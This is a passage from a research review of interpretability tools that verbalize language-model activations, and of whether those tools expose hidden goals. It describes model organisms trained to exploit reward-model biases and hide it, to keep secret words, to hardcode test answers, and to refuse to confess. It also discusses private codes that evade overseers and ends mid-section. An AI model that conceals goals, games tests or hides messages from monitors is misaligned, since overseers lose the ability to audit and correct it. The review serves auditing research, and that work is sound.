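The encoder handles each token separately. It compares the activation $a$, a list of 4,096 numbers, with 32,768 learned directions, one for each concept, and gets a score for every concept. It keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix then converts those 16 scores back into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the decoder can take in as if it were a token:

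$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The decoder is a copy of the subject model with a small set of trainable weights added.

In the first stage of training, the researchers cut passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. The subject model reads the first two parts, and the encoder converts its activations on the second part into concepts. The decoder then has to predict the third part, one token at a time, from the concepts and whatever tokens of the third part have already appeared. If $s_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $c$ stands for the encoded concepts, the loss is

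$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,c)$$

This loss is the log score from the prediction tests with its sign reversed, so better predictions make it smaller. The encoder and decoder both learn from it. The target is the real continuation of the web page, which may differ from what the subject model would have written. The researchers got slightly worse results when they tried matching the subject model's own predictions, although that seems closer to the goal.

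During this stage, in a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any token's top 16. The researchers added a loss term that pushes unused concepts toward activations they nearly match, which kept more than 90% of concepts in use.

In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user. For example, a system message says that the user is a woman, and the user then asks about brain fog. The decoder receives concepts only from the user's question and must choose which gender the model assumes. The researchers trained it on 78 such attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. Half of the training examples in this stage were still web text, to keep the decoder able to use the concepts.

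### Comparing the objectives

Huang and colleagues compared their encoder with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which also describe an activation by a short list of concepts but are usually trained to rebuild the activation. They added intermediate versions to see which part of the objective mattered. These versions put the rebuilt activation back into the subject model and measure how much its next-token probabilities change.

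| What the training rewards | How the concepts changed with more data |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation | Kept improving with 50 concepts per token, and overtook the prediction-trained encoder |
| Preserving the subject model's output probabilities | Leveled off, and covered fewer user attributes |
| Predicting the text that follows | Best below 36 million tokens, then leveled off around 100 million |

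The researchers judged the concepts by the simulation test used for neuron labels and by whether any of them could tell users with a given attribute, such as being married, from users without it.

They suggest that the plateau may occur because the prediction objective is too easy. Reconstructing an activation requires information about every high-variance direction, and more concepts allow a better reconstruction. Predicting 16 tokens of web text requires only the information that affects those tokens. Once the encoder supplies it, training gives little reward for learning anything else.

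On questions about users, however, the prediction-trained system did better. For comparison, the researchers froze the encoder from their best SAE and trained a decoder to work with its concepts through both stages. This SAE-based system answered poorly. After at least 36 million training tokens, the prediction-trained system, whose encoder and decoder were trained jointly, matched LatentQA, which reads the full activations.

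Unlike the SAE, the successful encoder was trained both on prediction and together with the decoder that used its concepts. Either difference could explain its success, so the experiment does not show that reconstruction preserves the wrong information. The SAE's concepts may have contained the answers in a form that the decoder could not easily use. Freezing both encoders and pairing each with a new decoder would distinguish between these explanations.

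Another of their tests favored the SAE. The researchers added a direction for a known concept, such as oceans or betrayal, to the subject model's activations, then looked at the descriptions of the 16 concepts in each dictionary that best matched that direction. Both dictionaries reliably contained something related, but the SAE's descriptions were directly relevant more often. The reconstruction-trained concepts were therefore better for someone reading descriptions, although the prediction-trained concepts were better for the decoder.

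### What training on prediction can lose

An encoder trained on prediction can drop anything its training questions don't need. Hiding the question from the encoder limits this, because its concepts must then help answer many different questions. But the concepts can only be as broad as the prediction task, and encoding a hidden goal that rarely affects the next 16 tokens of a web page would barely improve prediction. The encoder did lose some information. On one type of jailbreak, the decoder recognized the harmful request more than three times as often when it could read the full activations, even though it had never trained on them.

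The simulator may also interpret the explanation differently from people. The decoder isn't given the concepts' English descriptions, so it can use a concept in a way that doesn't match its description. In one example, the subject model assumed its user was male, and the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person might guess that connection, but for the added concept "dog", one of the matching descriptions was about plural endings in words such as "Worms".

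A short list also leaves plenty of room for a private code. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so the choice could carry about 196 bits per token, not counting the scores. Huang and colleagues call the decoder a very rough proxy for a human. They argue that the concepts would have to make sense to people if a person did the decoding during training.

An easier precaution is to use a reader that can't adapt. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* trains a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation. Part of the reward depends on whether a separate, frozen question-answering model can recover the content from the reconstruction. Because that model is frozen, training can't gradually give words special meanings that only the two models share. The reward still favors repeating the source text, though, which limits what an overseer can learn from the reconstruction.

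Training on a prediction score can work very well when the explanation is a general rule. Pres and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe what it will and won't write, and under which conditions, when responding to a category of requests, such as those about its identity or emotions. The model then responded to a request from that category without seeing the rule it had written. A jury of language models scored whether the response fitted the rule, and training made high-scoring rules more likely. This method doesn't use activations, but one could in principle train a verbalizer on a similar score.

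To test the rules, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash use them to predict refusals on 400 borderline requests. Before training, the rules made its predictions slightly worse, with a normalized gain of −9%. After training, the gain was 81%. In another test, Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse under its own rule. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after. Gemini had no part in the training, so a private code between the model and its jury can't explain these results. The rules also covered whole categories, so they couldn't succeed by revealing the outcome of a single case.

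The method can also train in the other direction, changing the model's behavior to fit its rules. This lowered the success rate of harmful requests on a safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalized gain was −29%. The jury's scores for agreement between explanations and behavior improved, although the model became no easier for Gemini to predict.

Here too, models without safeguards tended to settle on a vague rule for everything, "be safe", which is consistent with almost any response. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions and gave the jurors conflicting ethical views, since jurors who disagree about what is safe will also disagree about whether a response fits a vague rule. They also found that training needs requests on both sides of each rule. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that its rules about refusing rarely came into play, and a vague rule could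 score as well as a precise one. A verbalizer trained only on padlock requests that the subject model answers would have the same problem. It would get full marks for "the model helps with locks" and gain nothing by mentioning the neighbor.

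## Testing an explanation by editing it

A simulator can predict well from an explanation that names the wrong cause, if that cause and the right one usually occur together. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request that mentions a lock, and the verbalizer writes that the chatbot is worried that the owner hasn't consented. People who ask how to open a lock rarely mention consent, so the explanation would predict most of the refusals, even though consent has nothing to do with them.

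Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to finish sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". Munigety isolated fifteen internal features, each active mainly when a particular name was the right answer, so anyone who saw which feature was active could have made a good guess at the next word. Yet when Munigety removed all fifteen, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of the sentences. The features had some influence, but the most selective ones tended to have the least (a correlation of −0.56).

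Editing an explanation tests for influence more directly. The researcher changes one claim, and the reconstructor turns the new text into an activation. The researcher then checks how much worse the reconstruction is, or puts the change into the subject model and watches its behavior.

### Deleting and flipping claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from explanations of ordinary text and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, the error grew more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a false claim related to the text than an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy for individual texts, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

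Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth, since a measure of truth would penalize all false claims equally. That is a little harsh, because a false detail can still convey the right topic, as the claim about the Korean source did. But the overseer's difficulty remains, because a nearly correct claim can look as important as a true one.

Deleting a claim also removes its topic. If the reconstruction gets worse without "unclear whether the owner agreed", the reconstructor may only have needed the word "owner". In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto instead flips the claim, for example to "clear that the owner agreed", and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. The score for an explanation $z$ of an activation $h$ is

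$$\tilde r(z) = \frac{\cos(R(z), h) - f}{1 - f}$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction and $f$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. Chance is 0 and a perfect reconstruction is 1. If $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with claim $c$ flipped, the claim's grounding is the drop in the score:

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a threshold. For example, if the score falls from 0.84 to 0.81, the claim is grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

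Explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, but few of their specific claims were grounded. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% passed a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% passed 0.05 and 1.6% passed 0.10. Masking all the content words cut the score to 0.04, so the words matter together, but changing one specific detail usually made no difference.

These percentages are probably too low. In a check with topics that were definitely in the activation, the method recovered the right topic only 28% of the time. Many details may also be missing from the activation, because a probe recovered only about 6% of them after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. An ungrounded claim may therefore be false, or it may be true but affect the score too little to detect.

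Anyone who repeats this test should check the edits too. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases. In most of its bad edits, it also rewrote nearby text, and these extra changes inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. Another model got 99% of its edits right.

### Training the subject model to be readable

A grounded claim can still be false. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, which made every fact easy to check. One story put Mia in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Changing either "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1. The verbalizer and reconstructor were evidently using the wrong words as a private code. Such codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary NLA training. When the reconstructor hadn't been trained with the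 verbalizer, the coded words were grounded far less often, while true claims stayed grounded.

Rewarding the Qwen verbalizer for grounded text left the share of grounded claims about the same. The reward rose because the verbalizer learned to structure its sentences differently.

The proposed remedy, called RECAP, changes the subject model instead. While the model trains, small linear predictors try to recover chosen facts from its activations, and their errors add to the model's loss:

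$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, and $w$ is the weight on the predictors' errors. The model learns to store the facts in a form that a simple probe can read. Explanations from NLAs trained on the story models then gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, without private codes.

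The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. Dingeto chose 64 words whose presence in the recent text should be readable from the activation. The verbalizer's claims that one of these words had occurred were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A newly trained probe was much more reliable than the verbalizer. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.01 nats, which is within the noise, but by 0.14 to 0.20 nats when the list grew to 512 words.

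Developers would have to include RECAP in training and keep using it, because most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. RECAP also helps only with facts that someone has chosen in advance, so it is poorly suited to finding a goal nobody suspected. A model can also store a fact without using it. Replacing the activation that held the chosen facts barely changed what the model did, so an explanation can be true and grounded and still not help predict behavior.

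### Steering with an edited explanation

To find out whether a claim matters for behavior, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the edit back into the subject model. They reconstruct an activation from the original explanation $z$ and another from the edited explanation $z'$, and add the difference to the real activation $h$:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

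The original activation stays in place, including anything the explanation leaves out. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and at $\alpha = 1$ the added vector has the same length as the original activation.

The formula rescales the difference, so an edit that barely changes the reconstruction produces a vector as long as one from an edit that changes it a lot. A tester should therefore report the length of $\Delta$ before rescaling. Šekrst and Geld propose marking a clause as unverified if editing it leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and steering with the difference only if the reconstruction changes.

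Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried steering on the couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". They edited the explanation of the activation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

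Another method, direct patching, replaces the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, scaled to the original activation's length. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. Patching may have failed in Opus because the plan matters most at a different layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

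The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. The reward experiment avoids this problem. It uses the odd-number prompt that offers Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a single token, the ">" that closes the reward instructions. They averaged the vectors from five explanations and repeated the procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every reply was still a number. Since the edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", they consider the result evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model held before it chose a number.

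However, this behavior is fragile and did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface. If a model is already close to switching between even and odd, many different vectors might make it switch.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a better-controlled test on Qwen3-1.7B, which often interrupts its mathematical reasoning with a paragraph that begins "Wait". The last paragraph of each explanation predicts the text to come. Vitenko replaced it with a prediction of either doubt or a further step in the solution. The table shows how often the first sentence of the model's next paragraph expressed doubt after one weak edit ($\alpha = 0.25$).

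| Added to the activation | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts a further step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Editing the explanation to predict doubt made doubt more common, and editing it to predict a further step made doubt less common, at least where there was room for a change. At greater strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so a strong vector can change behavior regardless of what its text means.

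The edits worked even though this NLA reconstructed reasoning text poorly, with an FVE of only 0.30. One of the explanations Vitenko prints also quotes a sentence the model never wrote. So a successful edit to one part of an explanation is not evidence that the rest is true.

### What a changed output leaves open

A reconstructor can turn any text into a vector, whether or not the text is true of the activation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reward vector may work like a prompt stating that even numbers earn a penalty. The model might respond to that statement even if the original explanation was wrong. The experiment shows that the inserted content influences the choice of number, but not whether the original activation represented the instructions, a belief about the reward or a tendency toward certain answers.

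Steering can work without putting the model into a state it would normally reach. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish, when the examples in the prompt are scrambled. The vectors worked, but they were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on scrambled and correct prompts in one model, and 26 times as long in the other. When shortened to the length of that typical difference, they did almost nothing. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer also did almost nothing.

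The tests covered one task per model, chosen because steering worked on it, and used vectors that didn't come from explanations. Still, the rhyme edit needed a vector at least half as long as the activation. A useful comparison would be the length of the difference between real activations from couplets that end in "rabbit" and "mouse".

Another control would be to replace the verbalizer's explanations with hand-written text, which Vitenko acknowledges not having tried. If the difference between "even numbers earn a reward" and "even numbers earn a penalty" steers the model just as well, the success is due to the reconstructor and is no evidence that the verbalizer read the activation correctly.

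A random vector is also too easy a comparison. In one model that Shih and colleagues tested, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the right one, while a random vector of the same length had a much weaker effect. The reward experiment should therefore include other meaningful edits of equal length. The researchers could also change "reward" to "penalty" when the system prompt rewards odd numbers. If this edit changes the model's belief about the reward, the model should give more even numbers.

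Another control, which avoids vectors built from text, is to write a second system prompt that penalizes even numbers and copy the activation at its closing ">" into the original run. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this with prompts that differ in a suggestion, and gives examples in which the output moved toward the model's output under the other prompt. If the copied activation and the edited explanation have the same effect, it is more plausible that the activation carried information about the reward. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be getting that information from other tokens.

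The most informative control is to keep the edit and change the task. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the stored state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. Changing the move changed the result accordingly, so the edit wasn't just favoring one answer. In the reward experiment, a researcher could keep the edit and ask for a number that would earn as little as possible. The model should give an even number if it now represents even numbers as earning a penalty, but would still give an odd one if the edit merely favors odd numbers.

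None of these controls shows how reliably a verbalizer reports something that is in the activation. Bazzani and Mossing test this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* by adding a vector for a known concept to Qwen's activations, letting the model's later layers process the result, and having a judge check whether the explanation mentions the concept. They used 58 concepts but excluded xylophones, because that vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. In the standard version of the test, though, the added vectors are as long as a typical activation, and a goal that a model has learned to conceal may leave a much weaker signal.

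## Whether explanations reveal hidden goals

Two different goals can produce the same behavior on every prompt in a test, so an explanation can get a perfect prediction score without naming the right goal. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one product per request. It might be looking for the lowest price, or it might be steering customers toward a store called Acme. If Acme has the lowest price on all 200 test requests, a simulator given the explanation "wants the cheapest option" will predict every recommendation, and so will one given "wants to send customers to Acme". A simulator given "will recommend the Acme product" will also predict all 200, even though that explanation doesn't name a goal.

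The researcher can add 20 requests for which another store is cheaper. If the assistant favors Acme, the explanation that names Acme now predicts all 220 recommendations, and the one about price predicts 200, or 91%. In general, if two goals imply different behavior on a fraction $d$ of the prompts, naming the right one instead of the wrong one can't raise accuracy by more than $d$. Reporting the score on the 20 new requests separately is therefore better, because the two explanations score 100% and 0% on them.

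A few such requests are enough to distinguish the two goals. Suppose the assistant would recommend Acme on 90% of them if it favors Acme, and on 10% if it wants the lowest price. Each Acme recommendation then multiplies the odds in favor of the Acme goal by 9, and three in a row multiply them by 729. Another thousand requests for which Acme is cheapest would not change the odds.

This solves only part of the problem, because the researcher has to think of the rival goal first. For example, an assistant that promotes whichever store pays the highest commission will look loyal to Acme as long as Acme pays the most.

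Some goals also don't affect a model's behavior on ordinary prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model organism that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. An explanation that revealed this would be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't help a simulator predict the model's replies to anyone else. A prediction test would reward the explanation only if some of the prompts came from Anthropic researchers, and whoever wrote those prompts would probably already suspect the goal.

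Auditing games avoid this problem by testing directly whether an auditor can identify a model's goal. One group trains a goal into a model, an auditor investigates the model, and a judge checks whether the auditor's report names that goal.

### The reward-model audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a game of this kind on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that does whatever reward models will supposedly score highly. The model comes from an earlier study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and was trained in two stages. The first stage used invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences attributed to all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage used examples and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences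 and to conceal that it was doing so.

The five remaining preferences can separate rival goals, as the 20 extra requests do in the Acme example. A model that wants high scores would have a reason to act on a preference it had only read about, unlike a model with 47 unrelated habits. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model does adopt whatever it believes reward models rate highly, including behaviors that training never reinforced. This is good evidence for the goal, and it doesn't depend on a verbalizer. In the original game, three of four human teams found the goal using SAEs, behavioral attacks and analysis of the training data.

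Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the teams with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the earlier study. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, search its training data or use an NLA or an SAE. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model knows its odd behaviors exploit documented biases of reward models, not just list the behaviors. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand. They had also added a clause giving credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the older rubric had undervalued. The change is reasonable, though it presumably helped the agents with NLAs most.

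| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Both stages | Wins rose |
| First stage only, including the Oxford documents | No benefit, because search alone did well |

The percentages are from Anthropic, which calls the game a "toy model of misalignment" and interprets the results cautiously. Even with an NLA, an agent without training data failed at least 85% of the time. In a typical win, the agent made a request that triggered an odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and applied the NLA across the response. It then found explanations that described the behavior as an instance of "known reward model biases". SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual biases but not for the idea that connects them.

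Agents that could search only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search everything did worse because they expected the cause to be in later training and mostly looked there. An auditor who has the documents and a rough idea of what to search for may not need a verbalizer.

NLAs mainly helped agents connect odd behaviors they had already seen to the underlying goal. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. A prediction test could easily miss the benefit, because someone who has noticed a model adding chocolate to recipes can predict that it will do so again without knowing why.

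The success also depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers knew which layer to use because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the goal won't know which layer to use, and training NLAs at several layers takes a lot of compute.

It is less clear that the explanations revealed a goal rather than something the model had read. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so it had already been trained on the Oxford documents, although the text used to train the NLA didn't include them. A model that had read about these biases without learning to exploit them might produce similar explanations. Repeating the procedure on a copy that had been through only the first stage of training would test this. If explanations of that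 copy's recipes mentioned reward-model bias just as often, the mentions would be evidence only that the model knew about the biases.

### Secret words and implanted ideas

In most other tests, researchers plant something simpler than a goal. Anthropic tested its activation oracles on four auditing tasks. Three involved secrets that a model had learned to keep, such as a secret word. The fourth involved emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly more generally. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks. The exception was a task where well-chosen prompts could get the model to reveal its secret.

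These results probably overstate how well the oracles would find unknown goals, because someone auditing a new model wouldn't know to ask "What is the secret word?"

An NLA receives no question, so it avoids this problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested NLAs on 20 secret-word models for each of four base models. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same neutral prompt, subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the verbalizer the difference. At the best token positions, at least one of four explanations named the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need to think of a prompt.

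The researchers also counted how often each model's word appeared in the other models' explanations. Most words appeared far more often in the explanations of their own model. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in the explanations of all the models, so finding either one is weak evidence that an explanation has revealed the model's own word.

Further training gave the verbalizer a bonus reward whenever its explanation contained the secret word. On seven models not used in the training, the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, while wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the verbalizer still failed to find words it had almost never found before. The Qwen explanations also became less likely to use words that suggest concealment, such as "hint" or "secret". For an auditor, that loss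 could outweigh the gain, because knowing that a model is hiding something would be useful for any kind of secret.

The same paper compares methods on three models with emergent misalignment. A language model acting as auditor guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from each method's output, and each guess received a grade from 1 to 5.

| Method | Risky financial advice | Bad medical advice | Extreme sports | Average |
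|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Questioning the models | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering, and needs no training. The NLA did worse, partly because its explanations usually open with genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention finance only in passing. The auditor therefore mistook the format for the finding. Plain questioning also worked poorly here, because the auditor could send at most five prompts.

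All the methods in that table had access to the original model. Subtraction works well if the goal arose in fine-tuning and the developer kept the earlier version, but it is no use for a goal the earlier version already had.

To test the Predictive Concept Decoder, Huang and colleagues added concepts such as oceans to the subject model's activations and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The decoder had never trained on activations altered in this way. It still named a directly relevant concept much more often than LatentQA did, and much more often than the subject model did when asked about its own thoughts. But adding "oceans" to a model's activations doesn't give the model a goal involving oceans, and a decoder that detects the concept may not be able to tell a topic from a goal.

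Bazzani and Mossing's latent-knowledge task in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests for knowledge that nobody planted in the model. In this task, Qwen3-8B usually judged a writer's age, period or native language better from NLA explanations than from the text. Bazzani and Mossing chose these facts because they help a model predict the next word and because chatbots probably don't learn to report them. They removed every document that stated or directly implied the answer.

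So explanations can reveal information that a model has but can't readily report, even when no one put it there on purpose. This is encouraging for audits, but a model that can't report something isn't necessarily hiding it, and none of these facts is a goal. Testing a more capable model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, would require different facts, because it can report many of these when asked.

### Comparison with plain questioning

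A tool that finds a planted goal may be unnecessary if an auditor could find the goal by asking good questions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

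With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using activations. They used another language model to write many varied inputs for the subject model, such as the opening words of a reply for it to continue.

Activation oracles were among the strongest of the tools that read or change activations, beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. But how much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations, with the same training against confessing, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training, which also penalized examples of confessing, they lowered success by nearly 4 points.

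The results for one behavior show why it matters to compare an activation oracle with both ordinary chat and prompting tools. One model is skeptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, and 15 of 16 with each of two of the prompting tools.

An audit can also fail when the tool does find evidence of the behavior. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent had this evidence but still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A similar problem occurs in prediction tests when the simulator can't use a good explanation.

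In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control directly for what questioning a model can reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on up to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain the rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict the rest.

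Asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any tool when their explanations were truthful. When they weren't, only methods that measure how strongly each fact affects the output helped reliably, adding 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and a circuit-tracing method gave no reliable benefit. The comparison didn't include NLAs or activation oracles.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new case $X$, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's own explanation and $W$ the tool's output. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the evidence in brackets, then

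$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

If the model's output already contains a full explanation of its rule, the tool can add no information, so the right-hand side is zero and any apparent gain must come from something else, such as a better prompt. The bound is loose when the right-hand side is above zero. A gain of 5 points requires only $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats of new information.

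The researchers separately score whether the agent's stated rule names the right facts. A test with verbalizers should do the same, since a high prediction score wouldn't distinguish the Acme explanation from the one about price. It should also let the agent without the verbalizer ask as many questions as the agent with it, and include models that lie about themselves.

### Goals that nobody planted

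A planted secret may be easier to find than a goal that arises by accident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that narrow fine-tuning tends to add content to the activations that has no source in the prompt. For the secret-word models, a good strategy is to look at the start of the reply for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior is more often something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

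The investigators tested this on behaviors found in responses to real users' prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For each behavior, Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and judged whether a proposed edit would change how often the behavior occurred. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less.

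Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve predictions over the transcript alone, the result Bazzani and Mossing cite. It held for two subject models and for predictors from two other companies, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behavior. But among the edits that mattered, the NLA explanations stated that the feature caused the behavior only 0.6% of the time.

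This counts against using verbalizers to find causes, but less clearly against using them to find goals, because being misled by a parameter name isn't a goal. A persistent goal that shapes thousands of unrelated responses might well leave a concept in the activations that the prompt doesn't account for, as the reward-model goal did. Nobody knows whether an unplanned goal would resemble the reward-model goal or the parameter-name error.

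Model organisms can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the models from *Pando* had lost some of their general abilities. On average, they kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for how natural its written reasoning looks. The researchers retrained 80 of them with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, which undid much of the damage. The more a model's abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its hidden rule. Across 19 other small organisms, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. These are only correlations, but the logit lens may have done poorly in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged.

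Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the organism with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

Lowering $q$ repairs some of the damage but also weakens the planted behavior. A tester could lower $q$ as far as possible while the model still reliably shows the behavior, then check whether explanations still name the goal. It would also help to plant the same goal with several training methods, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and report each result separately.

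Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool struggling with simple planted rules is unlikely to solve a real audit. That seems right as long as the models are in good condition. Success with planted goals is harder to extrapolate, because a planted goal comes with a description. The Oxford documents gave Haiku a ready-made concept of reward-model bias, and the verbalizer could name it. A goal that developed from rewards on thousands of different tasks might not correspond to any single concept, and it might be hard to describe in a sentence even for someone who understood it.

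One partial substitute is an unplanned behavior that developers have already traced to a cause, such as the Russian replies from early versions of Opus 4.6. A tester could give an auditor the old model and see whether explanations lead the auditor to the faulty training examples. The test would also need a second auditor, for comparison, who gets only a description of the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four of the published NLA case studies, including the Russian replies, and found that Opus could guess the cause each time from such a description alone.

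## Whether explanations reveal deception and unstated reasons

An auditor who knows a model's goal may still not know whether the model is deceiving anyone. Suppose the shopping assistant that favors Acme tells a customer that Acme has the lowest price, when another store is cheaper. The assistant may have misread the price list, learned to add "lowest price" to every recommendation without comparing prices, or found the cheaper offer and withheld it. The customer reads the same false sentence in all three cases, so the sentence can't show whether the assistant lied. To find out whether a verbalizer can detect deception, a tester needs cases where it is already known whether the model was deceptive, and these are hard to find.

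### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

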